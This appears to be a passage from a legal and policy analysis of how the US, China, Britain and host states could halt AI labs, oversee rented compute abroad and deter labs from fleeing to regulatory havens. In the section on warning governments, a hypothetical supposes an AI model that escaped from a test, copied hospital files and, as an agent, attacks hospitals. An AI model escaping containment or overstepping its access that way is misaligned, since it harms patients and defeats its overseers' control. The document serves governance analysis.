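The Constitution would probably allow Congress to give the president a clear power to stop a training run. Current proposals are more modest. The Center for American Progress wants the executive to have a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review, and cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. A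 rule covering only deployment would still let a lab train a model and use it internally.

Free speech is the least settled of the constitutional limits. Some lawyers argue that a company expresses itself when it trains a model, others disagree, and the Supreme Court has not decided. A law about what models may output would be vulnerable, while a cap on the computing power used in a training run would be safer because it would apply whatever the model produced. The court also gives Congress some leeway on national security. In January 2025 it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, although the app carried the speech of about 170 million Americans.

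The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. Closing a data centre for good could therefore be very expensive. A pause might cost the government nothing, since the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

Due process usually means that a company must learn the reasons for an order and have a chance to answer them, although in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. The June letter fell well short of this standard, because according to Anthropic it gave no specifics about the government's concern. A court might also strike down an otherwise lawful order if it believed that officials had singled out one lab because of a quarrel, and Just Security reports speculation that they did this to Anthropic over its quarrel with the Pentagon. A temporary halt authorised by Congress and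 applied to every lab would avoid most of these difficulties.

### China and Britain

China's *Interim Measures* do not cover models that a company does not release, but Chinese officials can usually stop a company without citing a specific rule. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after it had listed its shares in New York, and kept it out for about 18 months. Neither company fought the decision in court. China is not known to have ordered a frontier lab to stop training, but nothing obvious would prevent it from doing so.

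A government's power to halt its own AI labs is limited by how much it knows about their work. When the scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies, the Chinese authorities stopped his work within days, and a court later sent him to prison. But the authorities seem to have found out about the babies only when the public did.

China's shutdown of Bitcoin mining is an even closer comparison, since miners also fill warehouses with specialised computers. The government ordered them to close in mid-2021. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of world mining fell from about a third in June to nothing in July, but was back to about a fifth by September because some miners had carried on in secret. Frontier training needs far more expensive equipment and would be harder to hide, but the episode shows that even a very powerful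 government may not be fully obeyed.

In Britain, ministers would need emergency powers or a new Act of Parliament to halt an AI lab. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them ban activities and confiscate property if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law is not enough. Regulations made under the Act lapse within a week unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a court might doubt that a disputed forecast about AI counts as an emergency.

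A new Act would be more secure, because British courts cannot strike one down. Parliament can also pass one in a day, as it did on Saturday 12 April 2025 to let ministers take charge of British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, where the Chinese owner was expected to close the blast furnaces. The government wanted to keep an industry running, as in most of the American precedents, but nothing in British law would stop Parliament from halting one.

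Britain controls only part of Google DeepMind. The lab has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to the American company Alphabet, and many of its researchers and computers are abroad. A British order could stop the work in London, but Alphabet could continue it in California.

### Making an order work

Releases are the easiest thing to stop because most American frontier models run on servers that the lab owns or rents, and anyone with an account can check whether a model is still available. The exception is a model whose weights the lab has published. Reddie notes that nobody can practically contain such a model, since people all over the world have copies. Stolen weights present the same problem. Leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish the weights of many of their models, so China would find it harder than the United States to withdraw an existing model.

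A large training run is easy to find because it needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but it is harder to supervise. The data centre often belongs to another company, in which case a government could order that company to cut the lab off rather than rely on the lab to comply. But the same chips can also run finished models for customers, so an inspector who saw a busy data centre would not know whether training had stopped. To find out, the government would need access to the lab's software and records. The lab could also resume training from a saved copy of the model once the inspectors had left.

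Research is the hardest part of a lab's work for a government to stop. Much of it consists of small experiments and code written by people and AI agents, and companies do the same work to improve their ordinary products. A lab could obey a ban on training large models and still use its existing models to invent better methods. To stop the research, the government would have to decide which software projects count as AI research and then check thousands of them.

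American officials are badly placed to halt their country's AI labs. Reddie reports that they learned of the flaw in Fable from Amazon's chief executive, who had passed on what an Amazon researcher found. But they have chosen to know less than they could. The Biden administration used the information-gathering powers in the Defense Production Act to make labs report on their training and safety tests, and the Trump administration revoked the executive order that required those reports.

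Staff can also take research with them when they leave. If a government halted only one lab, its researchers would probably join competitors, and California, where most American labs are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. If it halted the whole industry, their main alternative would be foreign employers. Chinese law lets the authorities cite national security to stop citizens from leaving the country. The American government can restrict what people tell foreigners about controlled technology, but it would have much more trouble stopping researchers from moving abroad.

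Governments may also need the labs too much to keep them closed, since an administration that depends on a lab's next model will be slow to forbid it. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court.

Economic dependence also makes a halt hard to sustain. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to settle the June dispute quickly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. That ban lasted less than three weeks and affected two models from one company, and customers could turn to others. A halt to all frontier training would threaten the value of labs, chipmakers and data centres, and pressure to end it would grow every week.

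### Who could honestly plead inability

The table covers what each government could do within about two months, if it wanted to.

| | Stop a release | Stop a large training run | End a lab's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, for models on a lab's own servers | Only on doubtful authority, unless Congress acts | No clear legal power, and hard to enforce |
| China | Yes, but it cannot recall published weights | Yes | Largely, if officials know about the work |
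| Britain | Yes, within Britain | Yes, for computers in Britain | Only the work done in Britain |

An American president could honestly say that he has no clear legal authority to stop a training run today. That would be a fair reason to ask a worried country to wait while Congress debated a bill. The reason would become less persuasive over time, because weak domestic law doesn't excuse a state from its responsibilities. He would also have to explain why he was much bolder in June, when he wanted to stop a release.

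China could not honestly claim to lack the legal power for any of the three. It could say that it had not known about a project, which is believable for a small team but not for a training run at one of its largest companies. Britain could truthfully say that it cannot stop what Alphabet does in the United States, and a country that objects to that work could reasonably complain to Washington instead.

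No government could guarantee an end to all frontier research on its territory. Due diligence doesn't require such a guarantee, but being unable to give one doesn't excuse a government for leaving large training runs alone. A government under pressure would do best to offer what it can deliver, such as a pause in the largest runs with inspectors in the data centres, and to admit that it cannot police every experiment. It should word the admission carefully, because rivals could cite it as evidence that the state is "unable" to stop a danger under the unwilling or unable test.

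## Foreign cloud tenancy and projects that span several countries

Many AI projects span more countries than Google DeepMind's. Labs often rent computing power in another company's data centre, an arrangement called cloud tenancy, and the data centre may be in a country where the lab has no staff. A government that objects to the project must then decide which government to complain to.

Suppose a French lab trains a model on 20,000 chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A Japanese cloud company owns the chips, which it bought from Nvidia under an American export licence. The lab's engineers stay in Paris and send their software and data to Johor. The machines there run for three months, saving a copy of the half-trained model every few hours. The engineers then download the finished model, and the cloud company rents the chips to someone else.

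### What each government can see and switch off

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, acknowledges in *Advanced Compute Resources* that different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own its chips, protect its software and use its computing power. What a government can learn about the French lab's project, and what it can stop, depends on which of these companies it governs.

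| Government | What it can find out | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| France (the lab's home state) | The lab's plans, staff, spending and test results | The whole project, by an order to the lab, but not the machines |
| Malaysia (the host state) | The building, its power use and the arrival of the chips | The electricity and the machines |
| Japan (the cloud company's home state) | The customer's name, the size of the rental and how heavily it uses the chips | The lab's account, by an order to the cloud company |
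| United States (the licensing state) | Who bought the chips and what they said they would do with them | Future chips, repairs and software support |

France can learn the most, because nearly everyone who understands the model works in Paris. Malaysia can stop the machines fastest but probably knows the least about what they are doing. It may not know the tenant's name unless its law requires the operator to disclose it. If the lab has been copying its saved models to Paris, it loses a few hours' work in a power cut in Johor, plus the time it needs to find other machines.

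The Japanese company can usually recognise a large training run without reading the lab's data, because thousands of chips work together at full load for weeks. Japan's government will know about the run only if it requires the company to report such runs.

The United States has the most power over the chips before they ship. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so Washington cannot simply turn them off later. Washington can also lose track of where they are. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), an article in a Chinese business magazine, cites Nvidia's statement that over 99 percent of the equipment it bills to Singapore goes elsewhere. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes advanced Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to the founder of Megaspeed, which had become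 Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

### Chinese labs in Southeast Asia

The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. Caijing reports that many of these companies train their models abroad and run the finished models at home, which takes less computing power than training. In Johor, Malaysia, the data centre capacity under contract rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300.

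*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. By the end of September 2026, American banks, hedge funds and pension managers had invested nearly $7.5 billion in China-linked data centre companies in the region.

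In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of getting round American export controls by training its models on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Caijing points out that renting the chips was mostly legal at the time, unless the customer was on an American blacklist or lied about who it was.

Even the company that owns the data centre may not deal directly with the lab. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. If an official had asked YTL who its customer was, YTL might have named only Speedmatrix.

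### Customer checks and export licences

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require companies that sell computing power to check who their customers are, keep records and report high-risk customers, much as banks have to. The requirement would apply only above a threshold of computing power, so most customers would be unaffected, and officials would revise the threshold as the technology changed. Egan and Heim also wanted the US government to persuade other countries to adopt similar schemes. Without them, a lab could rent from a foreign provider that doesn't check its customers.

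The Biden administration began work on a system for reporting foreign use of American clouds. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) traces this effort to an executive order of October 2023. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later.

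BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, was much more ambitious. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that it sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could buy no advanced chips. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable unpublished models. Cloud companies might have had to ask what their tenants planned to do with a finished model. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that in some circumstances a provider could be guilty of aiding and abetting a customer's illegal export. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

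The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on rented chips, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. In late June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Senator McCormick is a sponsor of the Senate version, and a statement from his office (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025) claimed that under existing law BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone trained a model on chips remotely.

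BIS then acted under existing law anyway, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone shipping or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of BIS's "total processing performance" measure, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, a small fraction of what a frontier training run needs. Linked data centres count as one, so a tenant cannot avoid the limit by splitting a run between them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally cancelled most of the diffusion rule.

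The new BIS rule on remote access avoids the gap in the law by regulating the chips rather than their rental. BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule narrows that position without fully reversing it. The rule is probably weakest on chips already abroad, where the only change may be who logs in. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable.

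The rule applies based on where a tenant's parent company is, regardless of how dangerous the model might be. The French lab could train any model in Johor without crossing the limit for Chinese customers. Egan and Heim's scheme is better designed for someone worried about a loss of control, because the amount of computing power triggers it.

### How Malaysia responded

The new rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. BIS cited the risk that chips would reach unauthorised users. The White House had accused a Chinese company of misusing a data centre in Thailand, and four months later Thailand was among the countries restricted as a result.

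Malaysia had a lot of investment to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. Before the rule was out, bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half the financing deals for new data centres had stalled. By 1 December Nvidia had told its local partners of a temporary halt in shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

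The Malaysian government gave way two days after BIS released the rule. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that on 18 November the trade minister said data centres should comply with the rule. He also promised to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once the US government had officially explained its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

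The United States could press Malaysia without arguing that it had breached international law, because Malaysia's data centres need American chips. A country that feared the AI being trained in those data centres, but sold nothing they need, could not count on the same response.

### American labs in the Gulf

American labs' largest foreign projects are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about what five large nuclear reactors produce. The Emirati company G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building it. OpenAI is to use a one-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE and planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In Saudi Arabia the state-owned company Humain agreed in November 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI.

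Under Washington's conditions, the UAE promised to tighten its rules against passing American technology to others and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The United States is therefore both the labs' home state and the state that licenses the chip exports, and it probably knows more about these projects than it would about a training run on rented computers in Johor. An American president would find it hard to tell a rival state that the UAE alone was responsible for a training run in Abu Dhabi.

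The Gulf states are nevertheless the ones within range of Iranian drones. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain on 1 March 2026, while retaliating for the American and Israeli campaign against it. The strikes were the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline, and that Iran confirmed it had targeted the company. Amazon said that about 60 of its services were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

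*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Iran also threatened other data centres in the region. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but have not disclosed whether the strikes affected them.

The strikes can't all be blamed on foreign tenants, since Iran was attacking the UAE and other neighbours anyway, and nobody has shown that it was trying to stop an AI project. But they do show that the host country can be harmed when a foreign company's data centre becomes a target. A rival that wanted to hit an American lab might well prefer to strike in Abu Dhabi rather than Texas, because that would be less likely to start a war with the United States, even though it would legally still be an attack on the UAE.

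### How the law divides responsibility

A state may regulate what happens on its territory (territorial jurisdiction) and what its own citizens and companies do abroad (nationality jurisdiction). Malaysia and France can therefore both make rules for the training run in Johor. Only Malaysia can enforce rules there, because a state may not send officials to act on another's territory without consent. France can enforce its rules at home, for example by having a court fine the lab in Paris.

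The American claim to control chips wherever they go is more controversial. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Several European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, told their companies to ignore him, and he lifted the ban that November. Malaysia has taken a milder version of the European position. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the new rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere.

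Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful for the helper. In 1986, for example, Libya blamed Britain for letting American aircraft use British bases to bomb Tripoli. According to the Commission, the helper must also intend to facilitate the wrongful act, although the article mentions only knowledge.

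Article 16 has little bearing on ordinary cloud tenancy, because it covers help to a state and the tenant is a company. Malaysia does not help France break the law by hosting a French lab, unless the lab's work counts as France's own or Malaysia is somehow assisting France's failure to regulate it. The article would matter if a government ordered its lab to build a system for attacking another country's networks and the host state, knowing this, supplied the electricity.

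Even then a court might be unable to hear the case. In 1995 the International Court of Justice refused to rule on Portugal's complaint about a treaty between Australia and Indonesia over the seabed off East Timor, because it would first have had to judge Indonesia's conduct in East Timor, and Indonesia had not accepted its jurisdiction. A claim that the UAE had helped the United States commit a wrong would face the same problem.

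Article 47 applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured state may pursue any of them, but may not recover more than its total loss. Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate mining that had ruined much of the island while Australia, Britain and New Zealand jointly administered it. The court held in 1992 that the case could proceed without the other two states, and Australia settled the following year for 107 million Australian dollars.

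In a cloud project, each state is more likely to have breached a duty of its own. France may have failed to supervise the lab, and Malaysia may have ignored a warning about the data centre. The Commission says that each state is then responsible for its own conduct, as Albania was in the Corfu Channel case even though Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines. How much each state must pay is less settled. When the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million in 2022, it said that one of several contributors may sometimes have to pay the full amount, while in other cases the amount should be divided among them.

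### Host state or home state?

The law gives some reason to put the main burden on the host state. Under the Commission's articles on prevention, if several states have jurisdiction over a hazardous activity, the duty to prevent harm falls on the one where it takes place. The host can also inspect the building and cut the power even if the lab's home state objects, which matters most when the home state supports the project. For example, if a country feared a Chinese lab's training run in Thailand, the Chinese government might refuse to intervene, but the Thai government could still stop the run.

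A government that controls a smelter's site can control its fumes, but an AI model can be copied out of a data centre in an afternoon and do damage from anywhere. Malaysia has no frontier lab and few people who could judge whether a training run was safe. If it were held responsible for every model trained in Johor, it would be guaranteeing the work of companies it barely knows.

The home state knows the lab much better and gets more of the benefit. Its orders can also cover everything the lab does, including the same run on other machines. There are precedents for requiring a government to supervise its companies outside its territory, such as the duties of states that sponsor deep-sea mining, but those duties come from treaties. The United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights say that states are generally allowed, but not generally required, to regulate what their companies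 do abroad.

On balance, the home state should have the main responsibility, because it has the best chance of learning that a model is dangerous and stopping it permanently. The host state should only have to find out who its large tenants are, ask whether anyone has assessed the risk, and act on a credible warning. Existing law tends to put the main responsibility on the host instead, at least for hazards that the Commission's articles cover, so governments would need to agree on this division before a complaining state could rely on it.

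The cloud company's home state falls somewhere in between. Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations partly through rules requiring cloud companies to identify customers, keep records, report high-risk activity and suspend access in defined cases. These rules would be stricter for providers with more leverage over their customers, and most of the factors that make a state's due diligence stricter would also make them stricter. Luo does not claim that companies owe a general duty under international law, and is mainly concerned with hostile operations that fall short of force. But the approach also suits training runs, since a cloud company can suspend one customer without cutting off the others in the same building.

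### Whom to warn first

Suppose India learns that the French lab will start its run in Johor in six weeks. An earlier version of the model escaped from a test and copied files from an Indian hospital, and India fears that the new one will cause more harm.

India should go to France first. French officials can question the engineers, examine the test results and order a delay that still applies if the lab switches to other machines. India should write to Malaysia and Japan on the same day, naming the lab, the cloud company and the data centre, so that neither government can later claim it did not know. India should also send a copy to the United States, which may be able to hold back any chips that have not yet shipped.

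If France refuses to act, Malaysia is in the most difficult position. Malaysia can ask the cloud company for a safety assessment and tell the company not to start the run without one. That would probably satisfy a duty of reasonable care, even if the assessment turned out to be wrong. Japan could order the company to suspend the lab's account, if Japanese law allows it.

The order changes if an agent in Johor is already attacking Indian hospitals. India should first call the cloud company, which can suspend the account within minutes, and Malaysia, which can cut the power if the company does not answer. The call to the French government can wait an hour.

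If the attack does serious harm, India would have its best claims against France, for failing to supervise a lab it had been warned about, and against Malaysia, if Malaysia had ignored the warning. The claim against Japan would be weaker, and the one against the United States weaker still, since licensing a commercial sale of chips does not make a government responsible for everything the buyer's customers do with them. But of the four, only Japan accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

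## Firms that move to escape restraint

If France ordered its lab to stop, the lab might try to leave. Opponents of AI rules often warn that strict rules will drive companies to a regulatory haven, a country that attracts firms with weaker rules or enforcement. A government under foreign pressure to halt a lab could likewise argue that doing so would only move the project to a less careful country. The strength of this excuse depends on how much of a lab can move.

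### What moves quickly and what doesn't

The times below are rough estimates for a large lab whose government does not interfere.

| Part of the lab | Time to move | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Days to register a new company, months to move the old one | Shareholders and tax |
| Staff | Weeks for a small team, a year or more for thousands of people | Visas and families |
| Model weights | Hours | Very little |
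| A training run | Days if enough chips are free to rent, otherwise months | Few data centres are big enough |
| Sales | Almost none, since customers use the model over the internet | The customers' governments |
| Large data centres | One to three years | Construction and power |
| Chip supply | Four years or more for a new factory | Scarce machines and skills |

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which a fast commercial connection can send abroad in under half an hour. But the weights are no use without chips to run them. In 2024, xAI filled a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 chips in 122 days. That was extraordinarily fast, and xAI started with an empty factory and brought in its own gas turbines. Chip factories take longer to build. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production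 there in late 2024.

Changing a firm's legal seat achieves less than it seems to. American tax law generally still treats a company as American after such a move if its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new company.

### Could an American lab leave?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a lab would have to take its chips, money, weights and staff to escape US control, and that the president could block nearly all of this without asking Congress. Shipping chips abroad counts as an export even if the lab still owns them. A frontier lab would need to move millions of chips, far more than the few thousand that smugglers move at a time. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is poorly suited to restricting an American lab's own training run, but it suits a move abroad much better because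 the move would almost certainly involve foreign banks or landlords. Any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to refuse the lab as a customer, so the lab might struggle even to pay salaries.

A lab's model weights are the weak point in any US effort to stop it from leaving. A reader who commented on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* doubted that any export rule currently covers them. The Commerce Department could send the lab a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, and it would have a better case this time, since sending weights abroad is more obviously an export than answering a foreigner's questions. But the letter would have to arrive before anyone sent the weights.

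Other readers pointed out that a lab could move to Europe and keep renting American data centres. The US government could still cut that lab off. They also noted that staff can leave one at a time. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French lab Mistral, and Washington did not object. But people who leave this way can't take the chips or the weights with them. They also have few places to go. One reader cited figures from the data company Crunchbase that put venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe.

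A frontier lab's threat to leave the United States altogether is therefore not very credible, but a threat to build its next data centre abroad is more believable and could matter a good deal over five years. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but it is no longer in force. Britain is more exposed because Google DeepMind already has an American owner.

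A home state that knows a lab is moving to evade a halt order should probably try to stop the move. Britain wrongly let a dangerous ship, the *Alabama*, leave, and arbitrators ordered it to pay the United States $15.5 million.

### Manus

The best-documented move by an AI company is that of Manus, a start-up that left China. Manus became famous in March 2025 for an AI agent that ran largely on other companies' models. It was not a frontier lab, and it moved mostly to escape the rivalry between China and the United States. *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), a column in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that an investment by the American firm Benchmark had already prompted a US Treasury inquiry. Manus announced in July 2025 that it had moved from Beijing to Singapore, according to Fortune (2026). In December Meta announced that it was buying the company, for about $2 billion,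 and that Manus would close its Chinese operations.

The Chinese government treated Manus as Chinese anyway. It barred the founder, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the purchase. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) describes a one-line statement of the decision that gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a particular company, as if to show that moving the company's legal seat made no difference.

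Meta complied, although the deal had apparently already closed. By June it had cut Manus's staff off from its internal data, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Meta had received about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, so it had a lot to lose. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that Tencent and other investors then bought back Meta's shares in Manus, and that Manus raised over $500 million in October at a valuation of $4 billion. Chinese investors now dominate its ownership, and Xiao and Ji can travel again.

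Singapore did not defend Manus, which had moved there, when China blocked its deal with Meta. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports a minister, Chee Hong Tat, as saying that a technology firm's home government decides whether it may leave. China has since tightened its rules on outbound investment. Lim and Loo (2026), in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*, describe regulations in force since 1 July that subject such investment to "full-process supervision" and tie it explicitly to national security. One lawyer told them that AI firms would probably seek approval whenever they were in doubt.

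China stopped the sale of Manus to Meta, but the consultant Duncan Clark slightly overstated its control when he concluded, "If you start in China, you stay in China" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*). Manus still has more than a hundred employees in Singapore, though all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing. China never tried to stop Manus's work, but it could hardly tell a worried neighbour that a Chinese-founded lab in Singapore was beyond its reach. Under due diligence, China's proven capacity to act would count against it.

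### Threats that came to little

No frontier lab appears to have changed its home state over AI rules in 2025 or 2026. American labs more often talk about leaving a market. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* recounts that Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then wrote within days that the company had no such plans. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, took quite a different tone in October 2025, when he told a Sydney audience that the company's models would be in Australia "one way or the other", whatever happened to copyright law. Digital Watch's *Lehane backs OpenAI’s Australia presence as AI copyright debate heats up* adds that he answered "No" when asked whether the country would lose data centres because of strict copyright.

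Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4, a set of models that anyone else could download, gave no rights to companies based in the European Union. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar decision the year before. But it kept its offices and other products in Europe.

Moving between American states is much easier, so threats to do so deserve more attention. In September 2025 OpenAI was reportedly considering leaving California because the state's attorney general might block its conversion into a more conventional company, with about $19 billion of investment at stake. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI may leave California if regulators block its for-profit restructuring* (2025) relays this from the Wall Street Journal. The attorney general allowed a revised plan the next month and said OpenAI had promised to stay. That dispute concerned charity law rather than AI. PYMNTS's *Colorado,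 Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) lists AI regulation as one of several reasons some start-ups were leaving Colorado, along with labour and environmental rules.

### Why a country might become a haven

Some governments have tried to attract labs that were in dispute with Washington. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, British officials drew up proposals for a larger London office and a second stock market listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, reports that after the June order an Austrian minister urged the EU to offer Anthropic a base with "legal certainty, market access, capital" and suitable values. The EU could offer Anthropic protection from sudden orders, but its AI rules are among the strictest in the world, and Britain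 was not offering lax rules either.

Other countries compete more directly on cost and regulation. Argentina promises large investors 30 years of stable tax and customs rules. Malaysia offers some AI businesses in its special economic zone next to Singapore a 5 percent corporate tax rate for up to 15 years. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties. Saudi Arabia went furthest that year, with a draft law that would let a foreign government's law apply inside a data centre on Saudi soil. None of these countries has set out to shelter a lab that another country has ordered to stop.

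A small country could still gain from hosting a lab that moves to escape restraint. Suppose the lab pays the country $100 million a year in taxes and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage around the world. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, ten times the tax. But a country with a thousandth of the world's economy would expect to bear only about $1 million of it. These numbers are invented, but the country would gain under a wide range of assumptions.

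The haven is also unlikely to have to pay for the rest. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He never sued, but even with one victim and one company, the case would have raised hard questions about which country's courts and law applied. Working out what a haven owed for a worldwide disaster would be far harder.

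But small countries are also easy to pressure, as Malaysia showed over American chips and Singapore over Manus. A useful haven needs both weak rules and a willingness to annoy a great power, and few places have both.

### Ships, taxes and dirty money

Shipping has had havens for about a century. A ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and owners can choose almost any flag. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half the world's tonnage, though few of the owners live there. A 1986 United Nations convention would have required a real connection between owner and flag, but it never entered into force.

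Port inspections worked better. In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in Paris in 1982 to inspect foreign ships in their own ports, whatever flag they flew. The authorities detain unsafe ships until the owner repairs them, rank flags on public white, grey and black lists, and ban the worst repeat offenders. They detained ships in more than 10 percent of inspections in the mid-1990s and in less than 4 percent by the mid-2010s. Better international rules on ship design helped, but inspections also gave the big registries a reason to care about safety, because detentions drive away customers. The system has little power over ships that never visit these ports, such as many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil.

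Tax havens proved harder to deal with until governments found a way to take away the benefit of using them. In October 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a haven charges 5 percent, the parent company's home country can collect the other 10. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The haven then gains nothing by charging less and might as well collect the money itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 percent in 2025. The OECD, which ran the negotiations, estimated in 2024 that the tax would raise between $155 billion and $192 billion a year. But in January 2026, after the Trump administration threatened to retaliate, the participating countries exempted groups with an American parent from both of the rules for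 collecting the difference outside the haven.

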